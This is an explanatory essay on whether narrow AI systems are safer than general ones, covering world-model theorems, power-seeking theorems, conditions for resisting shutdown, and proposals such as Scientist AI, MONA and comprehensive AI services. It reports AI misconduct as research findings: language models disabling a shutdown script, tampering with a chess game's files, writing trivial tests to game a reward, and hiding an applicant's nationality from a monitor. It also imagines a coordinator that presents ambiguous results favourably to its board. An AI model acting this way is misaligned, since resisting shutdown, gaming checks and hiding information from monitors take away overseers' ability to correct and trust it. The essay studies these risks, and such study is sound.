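Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions, though with some conditions, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

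For agents that randomise, the guarantee holds only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets would win half the time on average, so its failure rate could never exceed one half, yet its choices would give no information. Below one half, the error bound still shrinks as the goals get longer, but it is weaker. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19 with 25 attempts, compared with 0.105 for an agent that doesn't randomise. With 2,500 attempts the two are much closer, at 0.013 and 0.011.

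The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. There is no time limit, so after choosing its bet the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required attempts. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to win. Cifuentes points out that the agent might achieve such a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to true states that it can't see. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for slowness.

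Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the original proof, a bet on 25 attempts lists every order of successes and failures, which makes about 34 million alternatives. The new version needs only two, such as "the next delivery drains the battery" or "the next seven deliveries don't". For the cart with P = 0.2, these have probabilities of 20% and 21%, so a perfect agent chooses the seven deliveries. If the observer asks for eight instead, their probability falls to 17% and the agent switches to the single delivery. Those two choices place P between 0.188 and 0.204. In general, the error falls roughly in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. The proof requires an agent that doesn't randomise and, if it isn't perfect, has a failure rate below one half.

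Real agents are usually good at most goals and very bad at a few. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore assumed only that the agent does well on average over the bets, and allowed it to randomise. Under these weaker assumptions, lengthening the goals no longer compensates for mistakes. If the agent falls short of the best success rate by 10% on average, the guaranteed error never drops below 0.1, however long the goals are. Nayebi also emphasises that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

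Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reached a similar conclusion about agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose the cart serves two buildings with identical lobbies, but the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. To do well in both, the cart must remember something that identifies the building. If the buildings differed only in ways that never changed the best action, the cart could treat them as the same. This memory alone isn't enough to reconstruct how the building works. For that, Yamin and colleagues had to assume that the agent's success at extra goals, which test what happens next, can also be predicted from its memory.

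### One task under changing conditions

A narrow system has only one task, but people usually want it to keep working when conditions change, and that requires knowledge too. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, even if its objective never changes.

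Suppose a narrow system flags patients who probably have flu, partly by their temperature, and a ward starts giving everyone a drug that lowers fever. Because flu causes fever and not the other way round, the drug hides the symptom without curing anyone, and a normal temperature is no longer much evidence against flu. A system that has learned only that flu and fever occur together has no basis for adjusting to this change. A system that still makes good decisions when it is told about the drug must have information about whether flu causes fever or fever causes flu.

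The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the conditions it is trying to judge, so it covers flagging patients but not driving a cart. Yamin and colleagues note that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to sequential decisions in 2025. The theorem also assumes that the agent can cope with every mixture of a broad class of changes, which is far more than anyone would ask of a real product. Under these assumptions, the observer can recover nearly the whole causal structure, and the error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small.

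The causal model covers only the variables that affect the objective. A robust flu detector must model fevers, tests and drugs, but the theorem doesn't require it to model hospital budgets unless they affect which patients have flu. Richens and colleagues later observed that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. A table of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal in a familiar environment, but it generally doesn't show which of two simultaneous events caused the other.

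The more conditions a narrow system can handle, the more it must know about whatever affects its task, so there is a tension between making it reliable and keeping it ignorant.

### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They proved much less than the title claims, but people still cite the paper as proof that any competent system contains a world model.

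According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby actually showed that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then counted that policy as the model. But the policy could be to do the same thing in every state, so a valve welded open could count as a model of a water system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* offers a repaired version, but it shows only that a good regulator behaves as if it works out the state of the system and then acts on it, whether or not it does this internally.

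Virgo and colleagues proved a replacement that applies more widely. Whenever an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment. However, the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer interprets the agent. For example, we can reasonably describe a thermostat as having beliefs, but we learn very little from that description about what the thermostat knows.

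Control theory has a rigorous result of this kind, called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of whatever generates them. For example, a device that cancels a steady 50-hertz hum needs its own 50-hertz oscillator, which models only the hum.

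### Having information and using it

A printed list of the best first action for each of the 50,000 bets would contain a complete world model by the standard of Richens and colleagues, though a list can't plan anything. They are clear that they proved that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Prediction isn't strictly necessary for good decisions either. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a world model's predictions can't improve on the best decision its inputs support, because the model computes the predictions from those same inputs. However, the proof compares decision rules that have the same information and doesn't account for network size. As Dong and colleagues showed, the best policy can be far more complicated than the dynamics, so a network of limited size may do better if it predicts and plans.

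Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it actually does. They usually train a probe, a small program that reads some fact, such as the position of a game piece, from the network's internal activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes as it would if the fact had changed.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but a probe could read the contents of the 64 squares from its activity with an error of about 2%, compared with roughly 25% for an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered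 board.

A record of the current board isn't a complete world model by the strict definition, because it doesn't include how moves change the board. Richens and colleagues make this distinction and warn that a trained probe can leave it unclear whether the knowledge is in the network or the probe. The alterations are therefore stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy.

There is also evidence that a narrow network can look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with the program's search switched off so that the network had to choose a move in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns later with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the activity on the square where that later move would land damaged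 the network's immediate choice much more than disturbing most other squares did. Similarly, Bush and colleagues found in 2025 that an agent that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, without an explicit model formed plans internally and acted on them.

So even a network that has learned only one game can represent its environment and plan. What else it represents depends on its data. In 2024, Adam Karvonen found that a network trained on records of human chess games represented the players' skill as well as the board, because skill helps predict the next move.

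### Accurate predictors without a coherent model

Other networks perform well without learning a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could find routes between new pairs of points. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those turns, it included streets that couldn't physically exist. Forcing the networks to take even a few detours caused many of their routes to fail.

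This is consistent with the theorems, because the taxi networks never had the broad competence that the theorems assume. They did well on ordinary journeys, but not from every position or after every disturbance. In the same paper, an Othello network trained on randomly generated games had a much more coherent model than one trained on championship games, presumably because random play reaches many more kinds of position. In this small environment, the variety of the training games seems to matter more than the quality of the play.

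Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure in physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' paths accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law, which changed with the data sample they used.

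These failures only partly support the safety argument. They confirm that a system can be useful without a good model of its environment. But the taxi network failed when a journey didn't go as expected because its map was poor, and most buyers would ask the developer to fix that. The obvious solution is to train the network on detours, which would probably also teach it a better map.

How much a better model matters depends on what the environment contains. A perfect model of Othello covers only discs on a board. A system that negotiates with suppliers or runs commands on a company's computers works in an environment that includes people and machines. The theorems don't strictly apply there, since such an environment is neither fixed nor fully visible. Still, a system that could reliably achieve many long goals in it would very likely have learned a good deal about how those people and machines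 respond to its actions.

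## Does lacking a general world model prevent dangerous instrumental reasoning?

A system can't plan around its off switch if its model of the world doesn't include the switch. To that extent, the argument's fourth claim is right, and a system without a general world model is unlikely to reason its way to resisting its operators. Giving a system a narrow task doesn't prevent such reasoning by itself. Developers may also be able to prevent it in a system that knows a great deal, by shortening its planning horizon, restricting its actions or choosing its goal carefully.

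### Why so many goals favour survival

The worry comes from an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. They argued that agents with very different final goals should often find the same means useful. Whether an agent makes paperclips or cures diseases, it will usually achieve more if it keeps running, keeps its current goal, and gains money, computing power and information. If this instrumental convergence is real, we can predict some of what a capable agent will do without knowing its final goal.

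Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom joined, that power would help with most goals and that agents will pursue it. Nearly everyone could use more money, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The case for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the case also depends on whether developers can be confident before deployment that they have trained out the tendency to pursue power.

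Narrow systems may fail to pursue power simply because they have no information that it would help. A thermostat would control the temperature better if nobody ever unplugged it, but it cannot represent the possibility of being unplugged.

### What a system needs to resist shutdown

Suppose a caretaker switches the delivery cart off at six every evening, and the cart could make more deliveries if it kept running. Four conditions must hold for the cart to resist for that reason.

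| Condition | In the example | Narrowness that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| It represents shutdown | Its model includes the switch or the caretaker | Narrow knowledge |
| It plans beyond shutdown | It takes deliveries after six into account | A short planning horizon |
| It can affect shutdown | It can drive away or lock a door | Restricted actions |
| Shutdown frustrates its goal | It earns points for deliveries at any hour | None directly |

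Removing any one of these is enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists narrow knowledge, a limited range of actions and a short horizon as separate safeguards. The last column doesn't include a narrow task because delivering post is already a very narrow task, and shutdown still interferes with it. The company could remove the conflict by stopping each day's scoring at six, but that would change the cart's goal without making the system narrower.

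The safeguards can also fail once the system is in use. Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt, so a system may learn about its off switch from a document it reads while doing its task. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warned that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information its designers thought harmless. A system that can only write text can still affect its own shutdown if people act on what it writes.

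A system can also learn to resist shutdown without reasoning about it. Suppose that during training the caretaker switches the cart off whenever it passes his office, so it loses the rest of the day's points. If training counts later rewards, the cart will learn to avoid the office, even if it has no representation of a caretaker. This habit would stop working if he moved to another office, whereas a planner with a good model of the building could adjust. Narrow knowledge therefore protects better against flexible resistance than against fixed habits that happen to keep a system running.

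### A hallway and an off switch

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of the argument into theorems about Markov decision processes. A small environment illustrates how they work. An agent first enters either a state called "off", which it can never leave, or a hallway. From the hallway it goes to one of three rooms and stays there permanently. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw the reward for each of these five states independently from the same continuous distribution.

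A far-sighted agent maximises its long-run average reward, so it ends up wherever the lasting reward is highest. Because "off" and the three rooms are equally likely to be that place, the agent avoids "off" for three quarters of reward functions. A myopic agent compares only the two states it can reach next, "off" and the hallway, so it avoids "off" for half of reward functions.

Most agents are somewhere in between. Let γ be the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. Per step, "off" is worth its own reward, and the other route is worth

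(1 − γ) · (hallway's reward) + γ · (best room's reward).

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hallway's reward averages 1/2 and the best of three rooms averages 3/4. The probability that the reward for "off" falls below any given number is that number itself, so the agent avoids "off" with probability (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or

1/2 + γ/4.

The agent avoids "off" for 62.5% of reward functions when γ = 0.5 and for 72.5% when γ = 0.9. Adding rooms increases this share for far-sighted agents. With 99 rooms, a far-sighted agent avoids "off" for 99% of reward functions, while the myopic agent still avoids it for half.

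Now suppose the agent's description of its environment includes the hallway and the rooms but not the off state. Its reward function assigns values only to states in that description, so it can't have a preference about being off. It might still enter or avoid the off state as a side effect of going somewhere else.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward an agent can get from there. In the example, this is 0.75 for the hallway and 0.5 for "off". Their theorems don't require independent rewards, because they start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. If the four lasting states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and "off" gets the 4 in only six. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many arrangements favour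 the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. In the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of lasting possibilities, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's score.

These results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended them to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameter can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another.

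### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

The theorems are about what most reward functions favour, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. Thorstad gives the example of a man who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would make most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, without making him any more dangerous. For the same reason, knowing that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown tells us little about a system that people trained to accept it. Turner and colleagues agreed that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

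Thorstad also showed that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. Suppose a developer replaces "off" with "Dreamland", a set of 100 connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. A far-sighted agent now chooses Dreamland over the three rooms for 100 out of 103 reward functions, or about 97%. A sophisticated agent might treat all the Dreamland states as one because they are so similar. But if so, the number of states doesn't reliably predict its behaviour, which also undermines the original result about "off".

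Even if agents avoid shutdown, they wouldn't necessarily try to take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow agrees that very intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up.

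Tarsney defends a limited version of the original claim. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and that we know almost nothing about which results it values. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over those results. A surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened if it had been destroyed, and it can also do other things. An agent with random goals will therefore tend to choose survival.

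However, power can't rank every pair of choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes a single outcome should take the first option, while an agent that wants a single outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

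Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position. A protein-structure predictor has no prospect of such power, whatever its objective, and this is a stronger argument for narrow systems than anything in the theorems about shutdown. The predictor's limited abilities protect people, and its lack of a general world model matters mainly because it keeps those abilities limited.

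### Planning inside a game

A chess engine reasons instrumentally all the time. It sacrifices pieces for a later win, protects its king because losing it ends the game, and chooses positions that leave it more good moves. It also plans against an opponent who is trying to stop it. The power-seeking theorems describe an engine's world better than a chatbot's, since chess has finitely many positions and both players can see the whole board. Yet an engine doesn't resist when its owner closes the program, because every state it evaluates is a chess position and none represents a running computer.

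Narrow systems can therefore plan, and plan well, so the fourth claim is much more plausible as a claim about what they can plan about. A system with no information about people or computers can't work out how to manipulate either. This version of the claim is close to a truism, and the argument for narrow systems depends on how many useful jobs a system can do without such information.

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes a similar distinction. He examined the risk from systems that meet three conditions:

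- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

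A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. By Carlsmith's definitions, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. He thinks the same is probably true of self-driving cars, although one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of the situation. He adds that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI system will need for a task. Many jobs may therefore not need strategic awareness.

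Some tasks clearly benefit from strategic awareness. Carlsmith expects businesses, armies and political organisations to want systems that understand power, because they compete for it. He also observes that a system trained on large amounts of internet text is hard to keep ignorant of its strategic situation.

### Specialised planners and accidental ones

Carlsmith discusses specialisation as a further safeguard for systems that already meet all three conditions. A system might understand power well and be superhuman at one kind of scientific research, but be bad at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy. It would be much less dangerous than a system that was good at everything, and perhaps just as useful for curing cancer. A system can be specialised in this way without having narrow knowledge.

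How much the lack of a general world model helps depends on which skills the system has. A system that is good only at breaking into computers could copy itself widely, and one that is good only at biology could design a virus. A single narrow skill can therefore be enough for a catastrophe, and a regulator who only counted a system's skills would miss this. Several specialised systems working together could also amount to a general agent.

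A developer who doesn't want a planner may also get one by accident. Training selects a network for its score and doesn't directly control how the network achieves it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system is trained to leave mazes whose exits all have a green arrow. It may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits, and then if someone moves the arrow, it will competently navigate to the arrow instead of the exit.

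*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) suggests restricting the tasks on which developers train a system, so that it is less likely to learn to plan at all. A network that faces only a few kinds of situation can learn a good response to each, but if it faces many, it can't store a response for every one, and a general procedure for working out what to do becomes more useful.

The evidence from games suggests that a narrow task is not enough to prevent planning. The networks that learned to look ahead in chess and Sokoban each had a single task, but it included an enormous number of different situations. To discourage planning, a developer would have to limit the variety of situations, which would rule out many of the jobs that people most want to automate. But the networks' plans involved only chess pieces and boxes, because their training data contained nothing else.

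### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goal

If broad knowledge is too useful to give up, one alternative is to build a system that has it but pursues no goals. Bengio and colleagues propose such a system, which they call "Scientist AI". One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. The system is trained to estimate probabilities correctly, so it would have no goal that being shut down could interfere with.

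The proposed Scientist AI is almost the opposite of a narrow system. It would need to model deception and power-seeking well enough to predict the behavior of agents that engage in them. Its designers want to use it to help human scientists, support research on safer AI, and guard other AI systems. As a guard, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

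Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world. A published election forecast may change how people vote, so a forecaster trained on its real-world accuracy might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to keep the training objective of their proposed Scientist AI independent of its effects on the world. They also suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that its answers can't depend on the influence they would have.

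The harder problem is that planning might develop inside the system. Carlsmith, like Gwern, argued that planning can help even a system that only answers questions. He also argued that strong enough training on prediction could produce a planner without the system's designers noticing. Bengio and colleagues answer that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities. They argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution.

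There are reasons to doubt that training would bring the Scientist AI close enough to its objective to be safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no realistic training process produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because networks have limited size, data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best possible network. More computing can reduce some of these errors, but it can't replace missing data. The Scientist AI is supposed to handle gaps in the data by reporting its uncertainty, which would be safe if its uncertainty estimates were reliable. The design is promising, but it is still a research plan, and this important assumption has yet to be tested.

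The Scientist AI also faces Gwern's objection to tool AIs, that competitors will prefer agents that act without waiting for a person. Using it as a guard partly answers this, because companies could keep their agents. But people would then rely on the guard to detect harmful plans made by a possibly cleverer agent.

### Keeping the knowledge and shortening the horizon

Another alternative is to keep both the knowledge and the goal but train the system to look only one step ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

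r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive at each step to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent gains nothing by disabling a switch now to earn more points later, unless the overseer approves of doing so. In the hallway example, the myopic agent avoided "off" half the time because the hallway's reward was random. An overseer could change that by strongly approving of "off" whenever somebody wanted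 the agent to stop.

In the main experiment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. That agent's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times.

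The other two experiments had similar results. In one, an agent rewrote loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor looked for any mention of the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in its rewritten text and use it in the decision. In the other, a simple agent on a grid learned to obstruct a camera so that it could score twice with its blocks. MONA prevented both strategies without extra information or an overseer who could recognise the cheating.

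Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge several limits. MONA can't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is a good idea. If the overseer's approval depends on how actions turned out, the agent can again learn to cheat over several steps. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from this stage of training, so a model that had picked up long-term aims elsewhere might keep them. The experiments with language models lasted only two steps, far fewer than in the jobs companies now give agents.

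The method may also make agents less capable. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained a MONA agent not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm, but wanted it ready for much more capable ones.

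Carlsmith raised two general objections to relying on short horizons. First, people and institutions have long-term aims, so they will want systems that can run factories and companies for years. Second, a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, so a horizon that is safe for one system may not be safe for its successor. MONA partly answers the first objection, because the overseer can consider long-term consequences when evaluating the system's actions, but it does much less to address the second.

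### Evidence from general models

The agent that wrote easy tests so that its later program would pass is a clear but fairly mild case of instrumental behaviour in a general model. It learned to do this through repeated rewards, and it needed to know only how the tests worked.

In other experiments from 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the script so that they could continue, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, they did so in up to 97% of runs. All four conditions for resistance were present. The models could read about the shutdown, had work left to do afterwards, could edit the script, and had a goal that the shutdown would block.

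A follow-up at Google DeepMind found that the models stopped resisting when the instructions made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. This suggested that they had apparently treated the maths as their main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. That is reassuring about their motives, but it also fits the instrumental convergence argument, which says that a harmless goal can be enough to produce resistance. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that correcting such behaviour whenever people notice it could teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

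In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues, also at Palisade, came close to comparing a narrow system with general ones on the same task. They told language models to win at chess against a strong engine and let them run commands on the computer. Some of the models tried to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the file that recorded the position. The engine was also built to win, but it could plan only moves on the board. The models' broader knowledge and range of actions allowed them to plan ways of tampering with the game.

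However, the models were also much weaker at chess than the engine, which gave them a reason to cheat that the engine lacked. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of broad knowledge from the effects of weak play and access to the computer.

The same difficulty affects broader arguments about general systems. Maier and colleagues argue that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI favours systems that keep themselves running and resist control, because both help a system perform well. They conclude that developers need to limit such optimisation. But general systems usually have more knowledge, more skills, more freedom to act and longer tasks than narrow ones, and any of these differences could cause the behaviour they describe.

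None of these experiments varied a system's knowledge while holding its capability fixed. The data-filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues came closer, because the models differed mainly in their knowledge of sensitive biology, but those experiments did not test whether the models would resist shutdown.

A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could train two agents to the same standard on a job that doesn't require knowledge of computers, such as solving Sokoban puzzles, and let only one of them also learn how computers and their operators work. They would then give both agents the same tools and unfinished puzzles, and announce a shutdown. If only the agent with the extra knowledge interfered with the shutdown, that would be good evidence for the fourth claim. The test would be much harder to run for a job like managing a company's servers, because an agent that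 knew nothing about shutting down a computer couldn't do the job.

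## Could a collection of narrow systems be enough, and would it stay safe?

A collection of narrow systems could probably do most of the specialised work people want from AI, but someone or something must choose what the systems work on and combine their results. People could do this, though the collection may then be slower than a general agent. If another AI system does it, the collection may become a general system even though nearly every part is narrow.

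### Services that build services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. Companies already offered most AI as services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. He expected these services to multiply and improve until together they could do whatever a general agent could, and he called the result comprehensive AI services.

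Nobody could list every useful task in advance, so the proposal depends on services that develop new services. Suppose a museum wants to date pottery from photographs, and no system for this exists. One service interprets the museum's request, another suggests designs and asks questions, and others train a network, test it and monitor it in use. The resulting program can only date pottery, because the ability to take on new tasks is in the development process.

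Drexler argues that this is possible because AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Progress could then accelerate without any system rewriting itself, because stable systems would build other stable systems. Cheap automated development would also reduce the set-up cost that made specialised systems uneconomic for rare tasks in the earlier example.

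These services can have broad knowledge. Drexler thought a translation service would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. He considered it safe because each job starts with one text and ends with another, and because optimising the system for quality and efficiency would focus all its computing on translation. His case rests on narrow tasks and short horizons, so it could hold even if competence requires a broad world model. But his claim about focus is optimistic, because training can also produce abilities the developer didn't want.

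### Would the services merge into one agent?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) found Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. Ngo agreed that AI services would surpass people in many ways before any single superhuman AI existed. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent. If Ngo is right, Drexler's account could hold for the early years but no longer apply when AI becomes truly dangerous.

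One reason to expect convergence is that information gets lost between services. A molecule-design service might pass on its best structure and a score, but leave out a hundred near misses that would later explain a failure in patients. A single system trained on the whole job could use those near misses. Drexler replied to this kind of objection by pointing to human organisations, which divide knowledge and labour and can do things no individual can. For example, companies build airliners even though no single engineer knows how to build one.

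Long tasks are harder to divide. A developer can score a translation within a minute, but whether today's experiment was a good idea may depend on a plan that takes years to complete. But Drexler argued that even high-level design breaks down into separate subtasks, most of which don't require an agent. A system that can make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options and let people choose.

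Competition might remove those people, as Gwern predicted for tool AIs. Drexler thought the pressure would be weak in strategic planning, where it matters most. Speed is often critical for what he called tactical actions, but quality matters more in strategic planning, and senior decision-makers will probably want to keep their authority. This seems right about company boards but less convincing about start-ups, whose founders might gladly hand over authority if it helped them overtake a larger rival.

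Developments since 2019 have mostly favoured Ngo's view. One language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, whereas Drexler's account might have suggested a separate product for each task. These models also use search engines, proof checkers and other models as tools. This fits Drexler's remark that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones, though the coordinating system is usually the most general one.

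### A drug-development programme

Drug development is a good test of the proposal because narrow AI is strong in this field and the whole process often takes ten years or more. Drexler argued that diverse systems could automate and coordinate biomedical research without anyone having to define human welfare for a machine.

| Stage | What narrow systems could do | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
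| Choosing a target | Rank proteins by their links to a disease | Decide which disease deserves the money |
| Designing a molecule | Propose molecules and predict their effects | Trade effectiveness against side effects |
| Making it | Plan the chemistry and run laboratory robots | Redesign the molecule if a factory can't make it |
| Safety tests | Predict toxicity and read tissue slides | Decide whether a surprise is a reason to stop |
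| Human trials | Match patients to trials and analyse results | Choose what counts as success |
| Approval | Draft and check documents | Agree with the regulator on further evidence |

The decisions in the last column need information from several stages. Suppose three of 200 patients in a trial develop signs of liver damage, when one would be normal. The toxicity predictor had rated the drug safe. A statistics service calculates that chance alone would produce three or more cases about 8% of the time. The chemistry service could design a variant, but testing it would take a year, and the company has money for 18 months. Each service can do its own part well and still be unable to decide whether to continue.

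A human coordinator could make such decisions without slowing the programme much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year programme involves 30 major decisions and 100,000 small ones, such as which molecule a robot should make next. If all other work stops for a week while a committee makes each major decision, the programme takes 30 weeks longer, or about 6%. Having someone spend five minutes approving each small decision would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. The company can therefore keep people in charge of strategy with little delay if it lets software handle the small decisions.

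The committee's delay matters more as the narrow systems improve. If they cut the ten years to two, the committee's 30 weeks add 29% to that time, and a competitor gains more by automating the committee. Drug companies would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse, which limits how much time anyone can save. Software companies and traders don't have this wait, so they will face pressure to automate strategy sooner.

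An automated coordinator would need to know about regulators, competitors, investors and its own budget. It would plan years ahead, control money and laboratory time, and fail at its goal if the board cancelled the programme. It would therefore meet all four conditions for resisting shutdown, which here means cancellation. It might learn to present ambiguous results favourably so that the board kept paying. Human managers face the same temptation, but most also care whether the drug harms people.

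### The world model of a collection

Richens and colleagues' theorem that general agents contain world models depends only on an agent's choices, not on how it works inside. They did not apply it to collections of systems, so the following is an inference from their result. A set of services with fixed rules for combining their answers also maps goals and observations to actions, so we can treat it as one agent under the theorem. If the set succeeds often enough at many long goals in one environment, an observer could recover that environment's transition probabilities from the set's choices.

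Suppose one service forecasts only how often a delivery drains the cart's battery, another forecasts only how often the building's lift breaks down, and a simple dispatcher compares the two forecasts. An observer could work out both probabilities by offering bets to the combined system, even though neither service has both.

This puts two claims in the argument for narrow systems in tension. Each system may need only a small model of its own task, as the third claim requires. But the fifth claim is that the collection can meet society's needs, which means achieving many long goals, and those are roughly the conditions under which the theorem requires a broad model.

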